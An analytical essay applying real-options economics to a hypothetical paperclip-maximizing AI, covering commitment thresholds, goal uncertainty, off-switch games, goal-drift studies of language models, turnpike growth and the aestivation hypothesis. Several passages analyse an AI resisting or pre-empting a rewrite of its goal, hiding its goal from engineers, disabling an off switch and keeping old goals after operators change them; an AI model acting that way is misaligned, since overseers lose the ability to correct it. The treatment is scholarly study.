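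When r and δ are equal, the solution simplifies to β = ½ + √(¼ + 2r/σ²). With both at 4%, it gives these thresholds:

| Volatility (σ) | β | V must reach |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 6.2 | 1.2 × I |
| 10% | 3.4 | 1.4 × I |
| 20% | 2.0 | 2.0 × I |
| 40% | 1.4 | 3.7 × I |

As volatility vanishes, β grows without limit and the threshold falls to 1, which is the business-school rule. (If the payout rate is below the interest rate, the threshold falls only to r/δ, because V is then growing and can be worth waiting for even without uncertainty.)

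Suppose a project costs 1 and is worth 1.5, with volatility at 20%. Investing today gains 0.5. Waiting until the project is worth 2 gains 1, or about 0.56 after multiplying by (1.5/2)² to account for the delay. The agent should therefore wait, even though the project is already worth 50% more than it costs.

McDonald and Siegel were surprised that such ordinary figures could justify waiting until benefits were twice the cost. In the working-paper version (1982), they find that benefits should reach about 1.2 times the cost even for a project expected to lose 5% of its value a year, with the interest rate and the variance, σ², both at 2%. Their opening example is a canal through Everglades National Park. A government can reverse a decision to put off the canal but not the damage from digging it, so it should dig only if the benefits exceed the costs by some margin.

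With volatility at 20%, raising the payout rate from 4% to 8% lowers the threshold from 2 to about 1.4, because each year of waiting forgoes more of the payout. Competition has a similar effect. *Strategic investment under uncertainty* (Chevalier-Roignant, Flath and colleagues, 2010) surveys models in which the threat of preemption makes a firm invest earlier than a monopolist would. In the running example, the AI has ten years to make clips and loses a tenth of the factory's total output for each year it waits, so it should accept a much smaller margin than a firm with a 4% payout and no deadline.

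More volatility doesn't always raise the threshold. Investors often demand a higher return from projects whose risks they can't diversify away. McDonald and Siegel found that this premium can reverse the effect of volatility on the option's value. *The Effect of Uncertainty on Investment Timing in a Real Options Model* (2020) finds that the threshold can rise over one range of volatility and fall over another. An AI that maximizes expected clips doesn't demand this premium, so the simpler model suits it better.

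A more awkward difference between the firm and the AI is what unspent resources are worth to each. With r and δ both at 4%, a project worth its cost today has only an even chance of ever being worth twice that. In the other half of cases the firm never invests, but it still has its money and can spend it on something else. As with the failed bending machine, the paperclip AI gains from keeping its resources only if it has another way to make clips. For the AI, I has to stand for the clips that the same resources would make under its next best plan. If there is no such plan, I is zero and the AI has no bad investment to avoid.

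### When waiting gains nothing

An agent can be very unsure about a project and still have no reason to wait. Bernanke separates what an investor could learn by waiting from what it will learn only after investing, and points out that uncertainty affects the decision only if some of it will soon go away. If nobody were testing the new bending machine, the AI would lose 19 of its expected 100 units by waiting a year and would learn nothing. Likewise, volatility in the McDonald and Siegel model measures how fast news changes the project's value, so it is zero when no news arrives, however little the agent knows about the project.

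Sometimes the AI can learn whether the new machine works only by building a factory that uses it. If that factory had to be full-sized, waiting would be useless. But if it can be small, the AI can test the machine and keep most of its resources convertible. Suppose it puts a tenth of its stock into a pilot factory with the new machine, holds the rest for a year, and then uses the result to choose which factory to build. The pilot makes 10 units on average and the rest of the stock makes 109, for a total of 119, which is close to the 121.5 units the AI would expect if another company did the testing.

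McDonald and Siegel note that investors would also gain nothing by waiting if they could always recover the whole cost of an investment. *The Odd Notion of "Reversible Investment"* argues that the decision then depends only on whether the project's current net revenue covers the current cost of the capital tied up in it. An agent in this position doesn't need a forecast, because it can sell as soon as revenue falls short.

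Most real investments are only partly reversible. In *A Unified Model of Investment Under Uncertainty*, Abel and Eberly allow for a gap between the price a firm pays for capital and the price at which it can sell it. They find that the firm buys capital when the value of installed capital is above an upper threshold, sells when it is below a lower one, and does neither in between.

Suppose the paperclip AI builds the new machine today and finds out within a year whether it works. If it doesn't, the AI sells the factory and uses the proceeds to build an established one. If the sale would recover a share s of its original stock, the AI expects 100 + 45s units. Building now beats waiting when s is above about 48%.

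It may not get even that much, because the news that makes an owner want to sell also deters buyers. Pindyck observes that a steel company could sell its plant to another steel company, but would gain little by doing so once demand for steel had fallen. A bending machine that can't bend wire has the same problem. Pindyck adds that even new office equipment, cars and computers, which firms in any industry can use, resell for well below their purchase price.

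### What better forecasting changes

A very capable AI might predict the world much better than a firm can, which would give it less reason to wait on questions that have a fixed answer. If the AI could tell from the drawings whether the new machine works, it would build the right factory today and expect 150 units. Even an imperfect forecast could be enough. If it moved p from 50% to 70%, or to 20%, waiting would no longer be the best choice.

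Bernanke proves a result of this kind for an investor who learns from repeated observations, each good or bad. As observations accumulate, each new one changes the investor's estimate less. The investor then has less to learn by waiting, and should commit more for the same proportion of good observations. In Bernanke's model this comes from experience, but skill at prediction would have the same effect if it left the investor with as little to learn.

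Faster learning makes waiting both shorter and more attractive. If the AI could settle the question about the machine in a month by running its own simulations, it would expect about 134 units from waiting, compared with 121.5 if it had to wait a year. It should still hold its cash, but only for that month.

Some quantities, such as the price of steel, may have no final value to predict. Suppose the AI can always see steel prices one year further ahead than a human firm can. It gets each piece of news a year before the firm does, but every day it also gets news about the year after that. Its estimate of a factory's value therefore keeps moving almost as much as the firm's does, and a project has to clear almost the same threshold. The AI's advantage is that it learns sooner whether the project has cleared it. To bring the threshold close to 1, the AI would have to foresee most of what will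 ever affect the factory's value, including decisions that other people have not yet made. That is more feasible over a ten-year horizon than over an unlimited one because there is less to foresee.

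## Uncertainty about the agent's own goal

An AI may forecast steel prices perfectly and still not know whether it should make paperclips. Its final goal might be to make whatever its owners want, and their instructions might be unclear. Suppose it thinks they want either paperclips (goal A) or springs (goal B), and it will find out which in a year. It already knows how much a factory for each product would produce.

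### Why choosing later has value

Let V(a, g) be the value of plan a to the agent if its goal turns out to be g. Whatever g is, the best plan for g does at least as well as a:

V(a, g) ≤ max V(·, g)

Now average both sides over the goals the agent thinks possible. The left side becomes the expected value of choosing a today. The right side becomes the expected value of learning the goal first and then choosing. This holds for every plan, so it holds for the plan that looks best today:

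max E[V] ≤ E[max V]

The gap between the two sides is the option value. It is zero only if one plan is best under every goal the agent considers possible. If clips and springs both needed the same wire mill and nothing else, the AI could build the mill today and lose nothing.

The agent doesn't have to learn its goal for certain. Neth (2025), in *Off-Switching Not Guaranteed*, sets out a more general theorem that I. J. Good proved in 1967. If an agent will receive one of several possible pieces of evidence e, with probabilities p(e), then

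Σ p(e) × max E[V | e] ≥ max E[V]

Good's theorem assumes that learning is free, so that it changes neither the agent's options nor its values. In the running example, learning isn't free, because of the idle year and the conversion loss.

### How sure the agent must be before it commits

Let p be the probability that the goal is A. If the AI builds a clip factory today, it expects 100p units of value, since the clips are worthless under goal B. If it holds cash for t years, it can then build the right factory whichever goal is correct, and it gets 100(1 − c)(1 − t/T) units. Holding therefore beats committing to A when

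p < (1 − c)(1 − t/T)

With a 10% conversion loss, a ten-year horizon and a one-year wait, the threshold is 0.81. An AI that is 80% sure its owners want clips should wait, because it gets 81 units by waiting and expects 80 from building a clip factory today. By the same reasoning, it should build a spring factory today only if p is below 0.19.

If the answer takes five years to arrive, the threshold drops to 0.45. At even odds, the AI then expects 50 units from either factory and 45 from waiting, so it should guess which one to build. The break-even delay at even odds is about four years and five months. Slow learning can therefore justify commitment even when the AI has no idea which goal is right. A longer horizon favors waiting again. If T is 100 years, a five-year wait takes up only a twentieth of the period and the threshold is 0.855.

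The number of possible goals also matters. If the owners might want any of four products, each equally likely, a guess is worth only 25 units, so the AI should wait five years for the answer after all.

The answer also has to be fairly reliable. Suppose the odds are even and the AI hears after a year which product its owners want, but the message is correct only with probability q. Waiting then yields an expected 81q units, so q must be at least 62% to justify the delay.

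If an AI will never learn more about its goal, uncertainty about that goal gives it no reason to keep its resources convertible. Hadfield-Menell, Dragan and colleagues (2016) point out in *The Off-Switch Game* that an agent in a Markov decision process that cannot learn more about its reward function can replace all the possible functions with their average and behave exactly the same. An AI that will always be 60% sure its goal is to make clips and 40% sure it is to make springs should count each clip as worth 0.6 and each spring as worth 0.4, and build the clip factory today.

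All these figures depend on the assumption that a spring under goal B matters as much as a clip under goal A. Suppose it matters ten times as much, and the AI is 90% sure of clips. A clip factory is then worth 90 units, a spring factory 100, and waiting a year about 154. The AI should wait, even though its confidence is above the 0.81 threshold, because building a clip factory would lose so much if the goal were springs. When the AI is uncertain about what its owners want, it could perhaps set the exchange rate by what they would pay for each product. An agent unsure which of two moral theories is right may have no common unit, and its threshold is then undefined until it chooses one.

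### POWER from the agent's own point of view

POWER is the best an agent can do from a state, averaged over many goals. It has the same form as the right-hand side of the flexibility inequality. An agent that does not yet know its goal, and is deciding which state to be in until it finds out, can therefore read POWER as its own expected reward per step.

That reading is correct only if the average uses the agent's own probabilities for its possible goals, which may be far from uniform. The agent must also learn its goal when it reaches the state, before its next choice, because POWER is calculated as if the agent acts optimally for each goal from then on.

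This reading changes the best choice in some earlier examples. An agent that knew its goal would never hold cash that could buy any of three factories at a 10% loss, but an agent that will learn its goal only after its first move should, because the cash is worth 0.675 to it and any factory it picks now is worth 0.5 on average. Similarly, someone who will discover which career suits them only after enrolling should start at trade school rather than college, if the detour has no drawbacks.

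If the agent learns its goal more slowly, POWER overstates a flexible position's value to the agent. In a ten-year problem where the agent learns its goal after five years, the cash is worth about 0.34, and the agent should pick a factory at random.

### What a taste for flexibility reveals

Economists have studied the same idea by asking what can be inferred from an agent's choices about its uncertainty. In *A Representation Theorem for "Preference for Flexibility"*, Kreps (1979) considers a person who first chooses a set of options and later picks one option from it. Someone with a preference for flexibility always finds a set at least as good as any of its subsets, and may strictly prefer two sets combined to either alone.

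An AI that is sure it wants clips would pay nothing to add a spring factory to a list that already includes a clip factory. If it would pay something, and also something to add the clip factory to a list with only the spring factory, it acts as if it might turn out to want either. Sadowski, an economist at Duke University, writes Kreps's result as a formula for the value of a set of options M:

V(M) = Σ π(s) × max u(x, s)

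Here s is a possible future taste, π(s) is its weight, and u(x, s) is how much a person with that taste would like option x. The maximum is over the options x in M. This is E[max V] again, but recovered from choices instead of assumed.

As in the case of the valuable springs, the agent's choices don't separately reveal how likely it thinks a taste is and how much it cares under that taste. In the formula, doubling how much it cares and halving the probability leaves every choice the same. An observer who sees an AI use resources to keep the spring factory available can't tell whether the AI thinks springs are fairly likely to matter, or very unlikely to matter but enormously important if they do.

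An agent that expects to learn can benefit from flexibility without needing to keep more of it than an agent that doesn't. Suppose the AI is certain that it wants clips, but in year five it must also fill one order that matters more than all the clips it could make. The order will be for springs or fences, either would take a fifth of its stock, and nobody sells the materials before then. The AI needs to keep a fifth of its stock in cash if it will know by year five which product the customer wants, and two fifths if it will still be unsure, because it will then have to make both.

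The AI that expects to learn can therefore commit four fifths of its stock on the first day, while the one that doesn't can commit only three fifths. Information lets the AI do more with its reserve, which makes having some reserve more valuable but can make adding to it less valuable. So the prospect of learning is a reason to hold rather than commit when the choice is all or nothing, as in the threshold above, but an agent that can divide its stock need not hold back more because it expects to learn.

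### Expecting the goal to change

An agent that doesn't know its goal is in quite a different position from one that knows its goal but expects someone to replace it. Both may be equally likely to end up building springs, but they should value that prospect differently.

Suppose the AI is certain that it wants clips for their own sake, and there is a 30% chance that its owners will rewrite its goal in a year so that it wants springs. If it holds cash until then and the rewrite happens, the rewritten AI will spend the cash on a spring factory, which is worth nothing under the present goal. So the present AI has no reason to keep options open for a successor whose goal it doesn't share.

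| The AI's situation | Build a clip factory today | Hold cash for a year |
|---|---|---|
| 70% sure that its goal is clips, and will learn | 70 | 81 |
| Certain of clips, with a 30% risk of replacement | 100 | 57 |

The second row assumes that the clip factory keeps running after the replacement. It probably will if it is worth only scrap to anyone who wants springs. If the rewritten AI could sell the factory for its full price after a year, it would, and the present AI would expect only 73 units from building today. An agent that fears replacement therefore has a reason to prefer investments that are hard to undo, though this is a drawback for an agent that expects to learn.

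Governments can be in a similar position. A party that wants low public spending and expects to lose the next election can cut taxes and borrow, so that its successor has to spend money on interest instead of programmes the party dislikes. It can also sign long contracts that are expensive to cancel. Either way, it gives up some of its own freedom in order to restrict the next government more.

Kreps's condition doesn't allow for this, because under it a larger set of options is never worse. *Representing Preferences with a Unique Subjective State Space* (Dekel, Lipman and Rustichini, 2001) extends his analysis so that the agent can prefer commitment in some contingencies. Someone who expects to be tempted might give something up to remove an option, and an AI that expects a rewrite might do the same to remove the spring factory from the list.

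Besides committing its resources early, an AI can protect against a change of goal by preventing the change. Suppose that next year's clip factories will make twice as much from the same stock, so that waiting would yield 162 units if the AI kept its goal. With a 30% risk that the goal will be replaced, waiting is worth 113 units, which still beats building today. But the AI would now give up as much as 30% of its stock to remove the risk. Gallow finds a tendency to preserve present desires in many decisions, and this is one way it can arise. Here it arises because the AI has a good reason to wait.

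Whether an edit to the AI's goal counts as learning or replacement depends on its final goal before the edit. If the AI ultimately wants whatever its owners want, an instruction to switch from clips to springs gives it the information it was waiting for. If it wants clips for their own sake, the same instruction threatens everything it values. An engineer watching it hold cash and wait for instructions might not be able to tell which kind it is, and an AI that wants clips would have a reason to hide that.

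### Leaving power with people who know the goal

An agent that is trying to serve other people's wishes can also let them decide, instead of keeping its resources uncommitted until it learns what they want. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues' off-switch game is the standard model of this. A robot is considering an action whose value to a human, U, it does not know. It can act immediately without asking the human, switch itself off for a payoff of 0, or propose the action and wait for the human to either allow it or switch the robot off. The robot's goal is the human's utility, so both receive the same payoff.

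Neth works through an example from the computer scientist Stuart Russell. Rob, an AI assistant, is considering booking an expensive hotel for Alice. Rob thinks the booking's value to her is equally likely to be anywhere between −40 and 60, so booking it outright is worth 10 on average. If Rob asks first, there is a 60% chance that Alice approves, and the booking is then worth 30 on average. Otherwise she rejects it and the value is 0, so asking first is worth 18 on average.

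Alice in effect replaces U with the larger of U and 0, so deferring to her is worth E[max(U, 0)]. Rob can get only max(E[U], 0) by deciding alone, which is never more, by the flexibility inequality. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that deferring is strictly better whenever the robot gives some probability to the action being good and some to its being bad, provided the human always chooses correctly.

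The robot gains by waiting for the human's choice only if it sees that choice as information about U. If it thought the switch went off at random, it would do better to act if U looked positive and switch itself off if U looked negative. A robot that is certain of U has no use for the information either, so it will defer only if it is sure the human won't make a mistake.

Real people do make mistakes, and a self-driving car taking a toddler to nursery school should not offer the child an off switch. For a robot whose belief about U follows a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², Hadfield-Menell and colleagues show that the advantage of deferring over its best alternative is

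Δ = σ² × E[π′] − |μ| × Pr(C)

The term π′ is the rate at which the human's chance of approving the action rises with U. Pr(C) is the chance that the human overrules the robot's best guess. The first part of the formula is large when the robot is very unsure and the human can tell good actions from bad ones. The second part is the loss the robot would expect if the human overruled it at random. In the toddler example, the car is nearly certain what to do and the passenger's judgement is poor, so Δ is negative.

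*The Off-Switch Game* also argues against making a robot as uncertain as possible. A robot that is much less sure than the evidence warrants will keep proposing poor actions. In simulations with a designer and an unknown customer, the robot produced the most value when its uncertainty matched the evidence. Adding unwarranted uncertainty to increase its deference reduced that value more when the robot had more actions to choose from.

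### Reasons an uncertain agent might not defer

The main results hold only if the agent loses nothing by asking. Suppose the paperclip AI had to wait a year for its owners to say what they want and then lost 10% on conversion. It would ask only if it were less than 81% sure of the answer. Rob's incentive to ask can be far weaker. If the hotel's value to Alice were between −10 and 90, booking outright would be worth 40 and asking first would be worth 40.5, so Rob would stop asking if doing so reduced the payoff by more than 0.5.

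Mistakes in communication have a similar effect. Neth objects that the game gives the robot perfect access to the human's preferences, whereas a real assistant might mishear a yes as a no. In the second hotel example, asking stops being worthwhile once Rob mishears more than about 1.2% of answers. In the first, where Rob is much less sure what Alice wants, asking remains worthwhile up to an error rate of about 31%.

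Neth's other objection is that an AI might not value learning. Some decision theories give extra weight to the worst outcomes, and agents that follow them sometimes avoid free information because it might mislead them. Good's theorem also requires an agent to be certain that it will update its beliefs correctly. Exact updating is computationally intractable in general, so real agents will only approximate it, and any chance of a mistake makes it rational to refuse information in some situation. This shows that the guarantee can fail, but not that it often does. Costs of asking and communication errors seem more likely to matter in practice, because even small ones are enough to stop a confident agent from deferring.

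*The Partially Observable Off-Switch Game* (Garber, Subramani and colleagues, 2024) drops the assumption that the human knows everything the AI knows. In its example, a human wants to delete some files, and her computer is equally likely to run version 1.0 or 2.0 of an operating system. Only she knows which version it runs. The AI has code that is equally likely to suit 1.0 or 2.0, and only the AI knows which. Code for 1.0 is worth 3 on 1.0 and −1 on 2.0. Code for 2.0 is worth 5 on 2.0 and −5 on 1.0, which it crashes.

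If the AI always asks, the human's best policy is to approve on version 2.0 and refuse on version 1.0, for an average payoff of 1. If the AI runs old code without asking and asks only about new code, the average rises to 7/4, because refusing on version 1.0 then blocks only the code that would crash the computer. Under the best joint policy, the AI therefore sometimes acts without asking, even though the human is perfectly rational.

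This is less alarming than it sounds if the AI really shares the human's goal, because the human is then better off. Garber and colleagues prove that an AI can always defer if the human already knows everything relevant that the AI knows. In intermediate cases, however, some apparent fixes can make the AI defer less often, including giving the human more information, giving the AI less, and letting the two exchange short messages. If one side can pass on everything it has observed, the other can safely make the decision alone.

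*The Off-Switch Game* has a further limitation. Its robot learns about U only from the human's decision, and its deference might not last if it had other sources. It might disable the switch, learn what the human wants in some other way, and then decide for itself. An AI that read enough of its owners' correspondence could pass the 0.81 threshold without asking them. This does no harm if its conclusion is right, but if it is confidently wrong, its owners can no longer correct it. *The AI off-switch problem as a signalling game* (2025) similarly finds that, when humans have limited rationality, the robot will leave the switch alone only if it is still uncertain, though uncertainty doesn't guarantee that it will.

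### How stable language models' goals are

These arguments treat an agent as having a definite goal, or definite probabilities over several. Researchers have begun to measure how well this describes language models. In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 models to choose between two outcomes at a time, drawn from a set of 500 that included receiving a pet parrot and AIs gaining the legal right to own property. They repeated the questions with the options swapped, and fitted a utility to each outcome.

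Larger models gave more coherent answers. In the largest, fewer than 1% of randomly chosen triples of outcomes formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z, and z to x. When the researchers asked open questions, such as which painting the model would save from a fire, the largest models named the outcome with the highest fitted utility more than 60% of the time.

Mazeika and colleagues also asked models about futures in which the model's preference between two outcomes had reversed. The larger the model, the more its answers tended to disfavor reversals of its strongest preferences. An agent that judged a replacement goal by its present goal would show the same pattern. But the questions were hypothetical, and the researchers say the answers don't show present-day models actively resisting changes to their values.

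A model may answer separate questions coherently and still fail to pursue one goal through a long task. Arike, Donoway and colleagues (2025), in *Technical Report*, tested this by having four models manage a simulated investment fund, with instructions either to maximize profits or to minimize carbon emissions. They then used news stories and emails to push each model towards the opposite goal. They scored its drift from 0 (none) to 1 (maximum) and ran each test with 20 random seeds.

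When the instructions simply stated the goal, drift scores ranged from 0.51 to 0.93 for models told to seek profits and from 0.25 to 0.37 for those told to cut emissions. Telling the models to pursue only their assigned goal reduced the scores significantly.

Another of their tests is closer to the choice between holding and committing. The models' final goal was to minimize emissions, but they first had to make money to pursue it. Once the fund had made enough, they were supposed to sell the profitable, polluting stocks and buy clean ones. Claude 3.5 Sonnet switched almost perfectly even after 64 trading quarters of making money, while GPT-4o mini drifted substantially from the final goal after only 16. Models were more likely to hold on to polluting stocks they should have sold than to buy more of them.

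Arike and colleagues worry about *intrinsification*, in which an AI comes to treat a means such as money or power as a goal in itself. The paperclip AI would do this if it spent a year building up cash while it waited to learn its goal, then kept doing so after it learned the goal. But the drift in these models seems to come from imitating their own earlier actions rather than from a new desire for money. Drift was mostly much lower when the researchers replaced the money-making phase with filler text of the same length. When they instead filled it with nonsense replies in the model's own voice, drift grew with the number of replies. They call this evidence only suggestive, because most of the correlations were not statistically significant.

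Newer models do better, but not in every situation. In *Inherited Goal Drift*, Menon, Saebo and colleagues (2026) put eight models or model variants through a similar simulation. Apart from GPT-4o mini, every model tested under pressure kept to its goal for all 30 steps, with only minor fluctuations. But when the newer models took over from GPT-4o mini after it had drifted, several continued in the wrong direction, and only GPT-5.1 and GPT-5 mini consistently returned to the assigned goal.

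In another test, the researchers changed the goal in a model's instructions partway through the task. GPT and Gemini models adopted the new goal immediately. Qwen3-235B and the standard version of Claude Sonnet 4.5 consistently kept pursuing the old one, although a version of Claude that reasons at length before answering usually switched. A model that keeps to its goal under pressure may therefore also keep to it after its operators replace it with a new one.

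Models also seem to drift more readily towards some values than others. Saebo, Gibson and colleagues (2026), in *Asymmetric Goal Drift in Coding Agents Under Value Conflict*, gave three coding models sequences of 12 programming tasks, with ten runs of each experiment. Each model had an instruction that favoured one value over another, such as speed over security, while comments in the code argued for the opposite. GPT-5 mini at first followed the instruction to favour speed, but by the ninth task it was violating that instruction in every run. It showed almost no drift when the instruction favoured security and the comments argued for speed. Grok Code Fast 1, by contrast, drifted away from privacy when the comments argued that raw personal data was more useful. Saebo and colleagues acknowledge that the codebases were small and the choices somewhat contrived.

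Some of this drift could be a reasonable response to uncertainty about the goal. One comment was a notice that outside auditors had found a serious privacy violation and that the company had to stop exporting raw user data. A human programmer who read it might well conclude that the original instruction no longer reflected what the company wanted. A model that did the same would be learning about its goal, much as Rob learns about his from Alice, except that anyone able to edit the code could supply the evidence.

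The results of Menon and colleagues are harder to explain this way. In one test, models took over a fund full of clean stocks after the goal had switched to profit. Most identified the new goal and invested new money accordingly, but failed to sell the stocks they had inherited.

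## Long horizons and the growth of resources

In the simplest case, with a known goal and a predictable world, waiting only reduced the number of clips the paperclip AI could make, because its idle resources didn't grow. But the AI can make them grow by lending out its money, renting out its computers, and spending the income on more of both. It may then do best to make no clips for years, even if it knows exactly what it wants and what every plan will yield.

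### When to stop growing and start producing

Suppose the uncommitted stock grows at a rate g of 20% a year, compounded continuously, and that a factory makes clips but doesn't grow. If the AI holds its stock for s years, the stock becomes e^(gs) times as large. The AI then loses the share c on conversion and has T − s years left in which to make clips. Its total output is

10 × (1 − c) × e^(gs) × (T − s)

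Each extra day of waiting enlarges the factory by the same percentage, but it also takes a day off the factory's working life. When the end is far away, a day is a tiny share of that life, so waiting pays. Near the end it doesn't. Over a short time dt the stock grows by a share g dt, while the remaining time shrinks by a share dt/(T − s). The two are equal when T − s = 1/g, so the best time to build is

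s* = T − 1/g

At 20% annual growth, 1/g is five years, so the AI should accumulate resources until the last five years of its horizon and make clips only then, however long the horizon is. If gT is 1 or less, the AI gains nothing by waiting and should build at once.

| Horizon (T) | Units if the AI builds at once | Units if it builds five years before the end |
|---|---|---|
| 4 years | 40 | not possible |
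| 6 years | 60 | 55 |
| 10 years | 100 | 122 |
| 20 years | 200 | 904 |
| 40 years | 400 | about 49,300 |

With a 40-year horizon, the AI accumulates for 35 years and grows its stock to about 1,100 times its original size. It finishes with about 123 times as many clips as it would have made had it started building immediately.

In the six-year case, the formula recommends waiting for a year, but the AI does better to build on the first day. This avoids the 10% conversion loss, which one year of growth isn't enough to make up for. With this loss, waiting is better only if gT is above about 1.53, meaning that the stock could grow about 4.6-fold before the end of the horizon. At 20% growth, that takes a horizon of at least 7.7 years. When waiting is better, the loss doesn't change how long the AI should wait, because it reduces every later factory by the same share.

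The same calculation applies to every dollar of the stock, so the AI should convert everything at the same time. But if the first factory were more productive than the hundredth, perhaps because cheap steel was scarce, the AI would build a small factory early and let the rest of the stock grow.

### The turnpike theorem

A real stock contains many kinds of capital, which grow at different rates. Economists have worked out which mix an agent should hold if it cares only about what it has at the end. Khan and Piazza (2009), in *Classical Turnpike Theory and the Economics of Forestry*, trace the answer to a 1949 memorandum by Paul Samuelson. It reached a wider public in a 1958 book by Robert Dorfman, Samuelson and Robert Solow.

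The mathematician John von Neumann modelled economic growth as a set of production processes that turn one bundle of goods into another, one period later. Doubling the inputs doubles the outputs, and nothing enters from outside. One mix of goods can grow faster than any other while keeping its proportions. Suppose a planner wants to finish with as much as possible of a different mix, say many tractors and only a little steel. The *turnpike theorem* is the result that, if the plan is long enough, the planner should move to the fastest-growing mix, stay close to it for most of the time, and shift towards tractors only near the end.

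*Optimal Growth* explains that the name comes from a comparison with roads. A turnpike is a fast road that rarely runs all the way from a traveler's starting point to their destination. On a long trip, it is still best to join it soon after leaving and stay on it until the destination is near.

Radner (1973), in *Paths of Economic Growth that are Optimal*, proved a version for a planner who judges a path only by its final state. Every best path must stay close to the fastest-growing path, the turnpike, for all but a limited number of periods, and the limit is the same however long the path is. If the limit were eight periods, a ten-period plan might spend only two near the turnpike, but a thousand-period plan would spend at least 992 there. The five years of production at the end of the paperclip AI's plan follow the same pattern.

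The two most restrictive conditions in Radner's theorem concern preferences and technology. The planner's preference must be homogeneous, meaning that scaling two final stocks by the same factor never changes which one the planner prefers. The fastest-growing mix must also be the only one that earns the highest profit at the model's equilibrium prices. *A Twisted Turnpike* (Keeler, 1970) studies how much of the theory still holds when production possibilities change over time, as they surely would for an AI that kept inventing better machines.

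Later economists also used "turnpike" for theorems about plans with no end date. Khan and Piazza (2018), in *Turnpike Theory, a Current Perspective*, distinguish these from the original result, which is about long but finite plans. The original result is the relevant one for an agent with a horizon T.

### Growth and flexibility are different reasons to delay

The turnpike theorem does not require the fastest-growing mix to be easy to convert into other things. Khan and Piazza, for example, study a planner who receives a forest with trees of various ages and must eventually hand it over in a specified state. Over a long but finite period, the best plan keeps the forest close to the mix of ages that gives the largest sustainable yield of timber. Young trees take a long time to become old ones, so this forest is productive but hard to convert.

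Suppose the paperclip AI can hold cash and computers, which grow at 5% a year and lose 10% of their value on conversion. It can also own a plant that builds copies of itself, which grows at 20% a year but loses half its value when converted into a clip factory. The plant is the better holding if the AI waits more than about four years to convert, because the conversion loss occurs only once while the growth compounds. With a 40-year horizon, the best plan using cash and computers yields about 490 units, and the best plan using the self-copying plant yields about 27,400.

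An agent can even accumulate without holding any convertible power. For example, an AI might have access to machines that can only copy themselves or make clips. If they copy themselves at 20% a year, the AI should put its whole stock into them on the first day, let them multiply for five years, and then switch them all to making clips. This commits it fully to clips from the start, although it makes none until the sixth year. Over ten years it makes 136 units, compared with the 122 it can make by accumulating cash first.

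So an observer who sees an AI gather resources for years can't infer that it is unsure of its goal or keeping its options open. The kinds of assets it gathers are better evidence. An AI that is waiting to learn its goal should prefer assets that would serve any of the goals it thinks possible, even if they grow slowly. An AI that is waiting only for growth should take the fastest-growing assets that it can eventually turn into clips.

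### Discounting

An impatient agent gains less from growth. Suppose the AI discounts at a rate ρ, so that a clip made t years from now counts for e^(−ρt) of a clip made today. (If each step is a year, the discount factor γ is e^(−ρ).) The best time to build is then

s* = T − (1/ρ) × ln(g/(g − ρ))

provided that g is greater than ρ. Putting off production by a year gives the AI a larger factory but makes all its clips count for less. If ρ is at least as large as g, the loss always cancels the gain or exceeds it, so accumulation never pays, even with an unlimited horizon. At 20% growth, an AI whose γ is below about 0.82 a year should commit at once.

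A much lower discount rate can change the decision when the horizon is short. With ρ at 10% and a ten-year horizon, building at once is worth 63 units in today's terms, and the best plan with a wait is worth 61. With a 40-year horizon, the same AI should still wait about 33 years, because that is worth 12.5 times as much as building at once.

### Agents that never stop waiting

Now suppose there is no end date. If the AI builds after s years, the discounted value of its clips is proportional to e^((g − ρ)s), which rises with s as long as g is greater than ρ. With growth at 20% and discounting at 10%, each additional year of waiting raises that value by about 10.5%. An AI that decides each year whether to wait another will therefore always wait, and will never make a clip.

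Never building is the worst plan, worth zero. Building in year 100 is far better, and building in year 101 is better still. Since a later date is always better, there is no best date and so no optimal policy. An AI in this position would have to pick a date by some other rule. One simple rule would be to accept any plan that is good enough.

In practice, several things would end the waiting, most obviously the limits on growth. If the stock could grow at 20% a year only until it was 50 times its original size, it would reach that size after about 19.6 years, and the AI should then build. If growth slowed gradually, an AI with no end date should build when the growth rate fell to its discount rate.

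The risk of loss can also remove the reason to wait before building. A constant yearly risk h of losing everything, whether or not the AI has built a factory, has the same effect as adding h to the discount rate. If the risk applies only to the uncommitted stock, as it might if rivals could seize cash more easily than a factory, it lowers the effective growth rate from g to g − h. The AI should then produce for the last 1/(g − h) years of its horizon. If g is 20% and h is 10%, that period is ten years, so an AI with a ten-year horizon should build at once.

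Waiting can still be the best choice when there is a small risk of losing the uncommitted stock. If that risk is 2% each year, an AI with a 40-year horizon should wait about 34 years before building. It has roughly an even chance of losing everything in that time and making no clips. But on average it makes about 62 times as many clips as it would by building at once, and an agent that maximizes expected clips cares only about the average.

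### Waiting for a colder universe

Sandberg, Armstrong and Ćirković (2017) take this reasoning about as far as it can go. In *That is not dead which can eternal lie*, they suggest that advanced civilizations may have expanded early, gained control of raw materials, and then gone dormant until the universe is colder. This would answer the Fermi question of why we see no sign of aliens. They call it the *aestivation hypothesis*, after the way some animals sleep through hot summers.

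The minimum energy needed to erase a bit of information is proportional to the temperature at which the computer gets rid of its heat. Computers can avoid most erasures by running reversibly, but they must still erase bits to correct errors. The background radiation that fills space is now about 3 degrees above absolute zero, and in about 1.4 trillion years it will reach a final temperature of roughly 3 × 10^−30 degrees. A joule saved until then would support about 10^30 times as much computation as a joule used today. By this reckoning, the Earth's mass and energy, used then, would support more computation than burning the whole observable universe would today.

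The civilization's stock doesn't grow during this wait, but each joule can do more, which has the same effect in the formula. A 10^30-fold gain over 1.4 trillion years amounts to growth of only about one part in 20 billion a year. A civilization that discounted the future faster than that, or faced a greater yearly risk of destruction, would do better not to wait until the end.

Sandberg and colleagues argue that mature civilizations would have minimized their risks and would have little reason to discount heavily. They also suggest that a civilization could slow or suspend its own thinking so that the wait would seem instant. This would remove impatience but wouldn't protect the civilization from being destroyed while it slept, so it would have to keep its risk low by other means.

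They also consider the problem of an agent that never stops waiting, which they call the "paradox of the indefinitely postponed splurge". They resolve it by pointing out that the temperature eventually stops falling, after which the agent gains nothing by waiting longer. They suggest that it may also make sense to stop earlier, in about 270 billion years, because error rates will no longer depend on temperature by then.

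Bennett, Hanson and Riedel (2019), in *Comment on 'The aestivation hypothesis for resolving Fermi's paradox'*, reply that the gain from waiting mostly doesn't exist. In their view, a civilization that erases bits uses up *negentropy*, the amount by which physical systems fall short of complete disorder. One bit of negentropy erases one bit of error, whatever the temperature of the surroundings. The original argument assumes that a computer can get rid of disorder only by sending it into the background radiation, but the present universe has many other places to put it. Any hot object and any cold one can drive an engine that erases bits until the two objects reach the same temperature. This doesn't involve the background radiation, so a civilization can do it today without giving up anything later.

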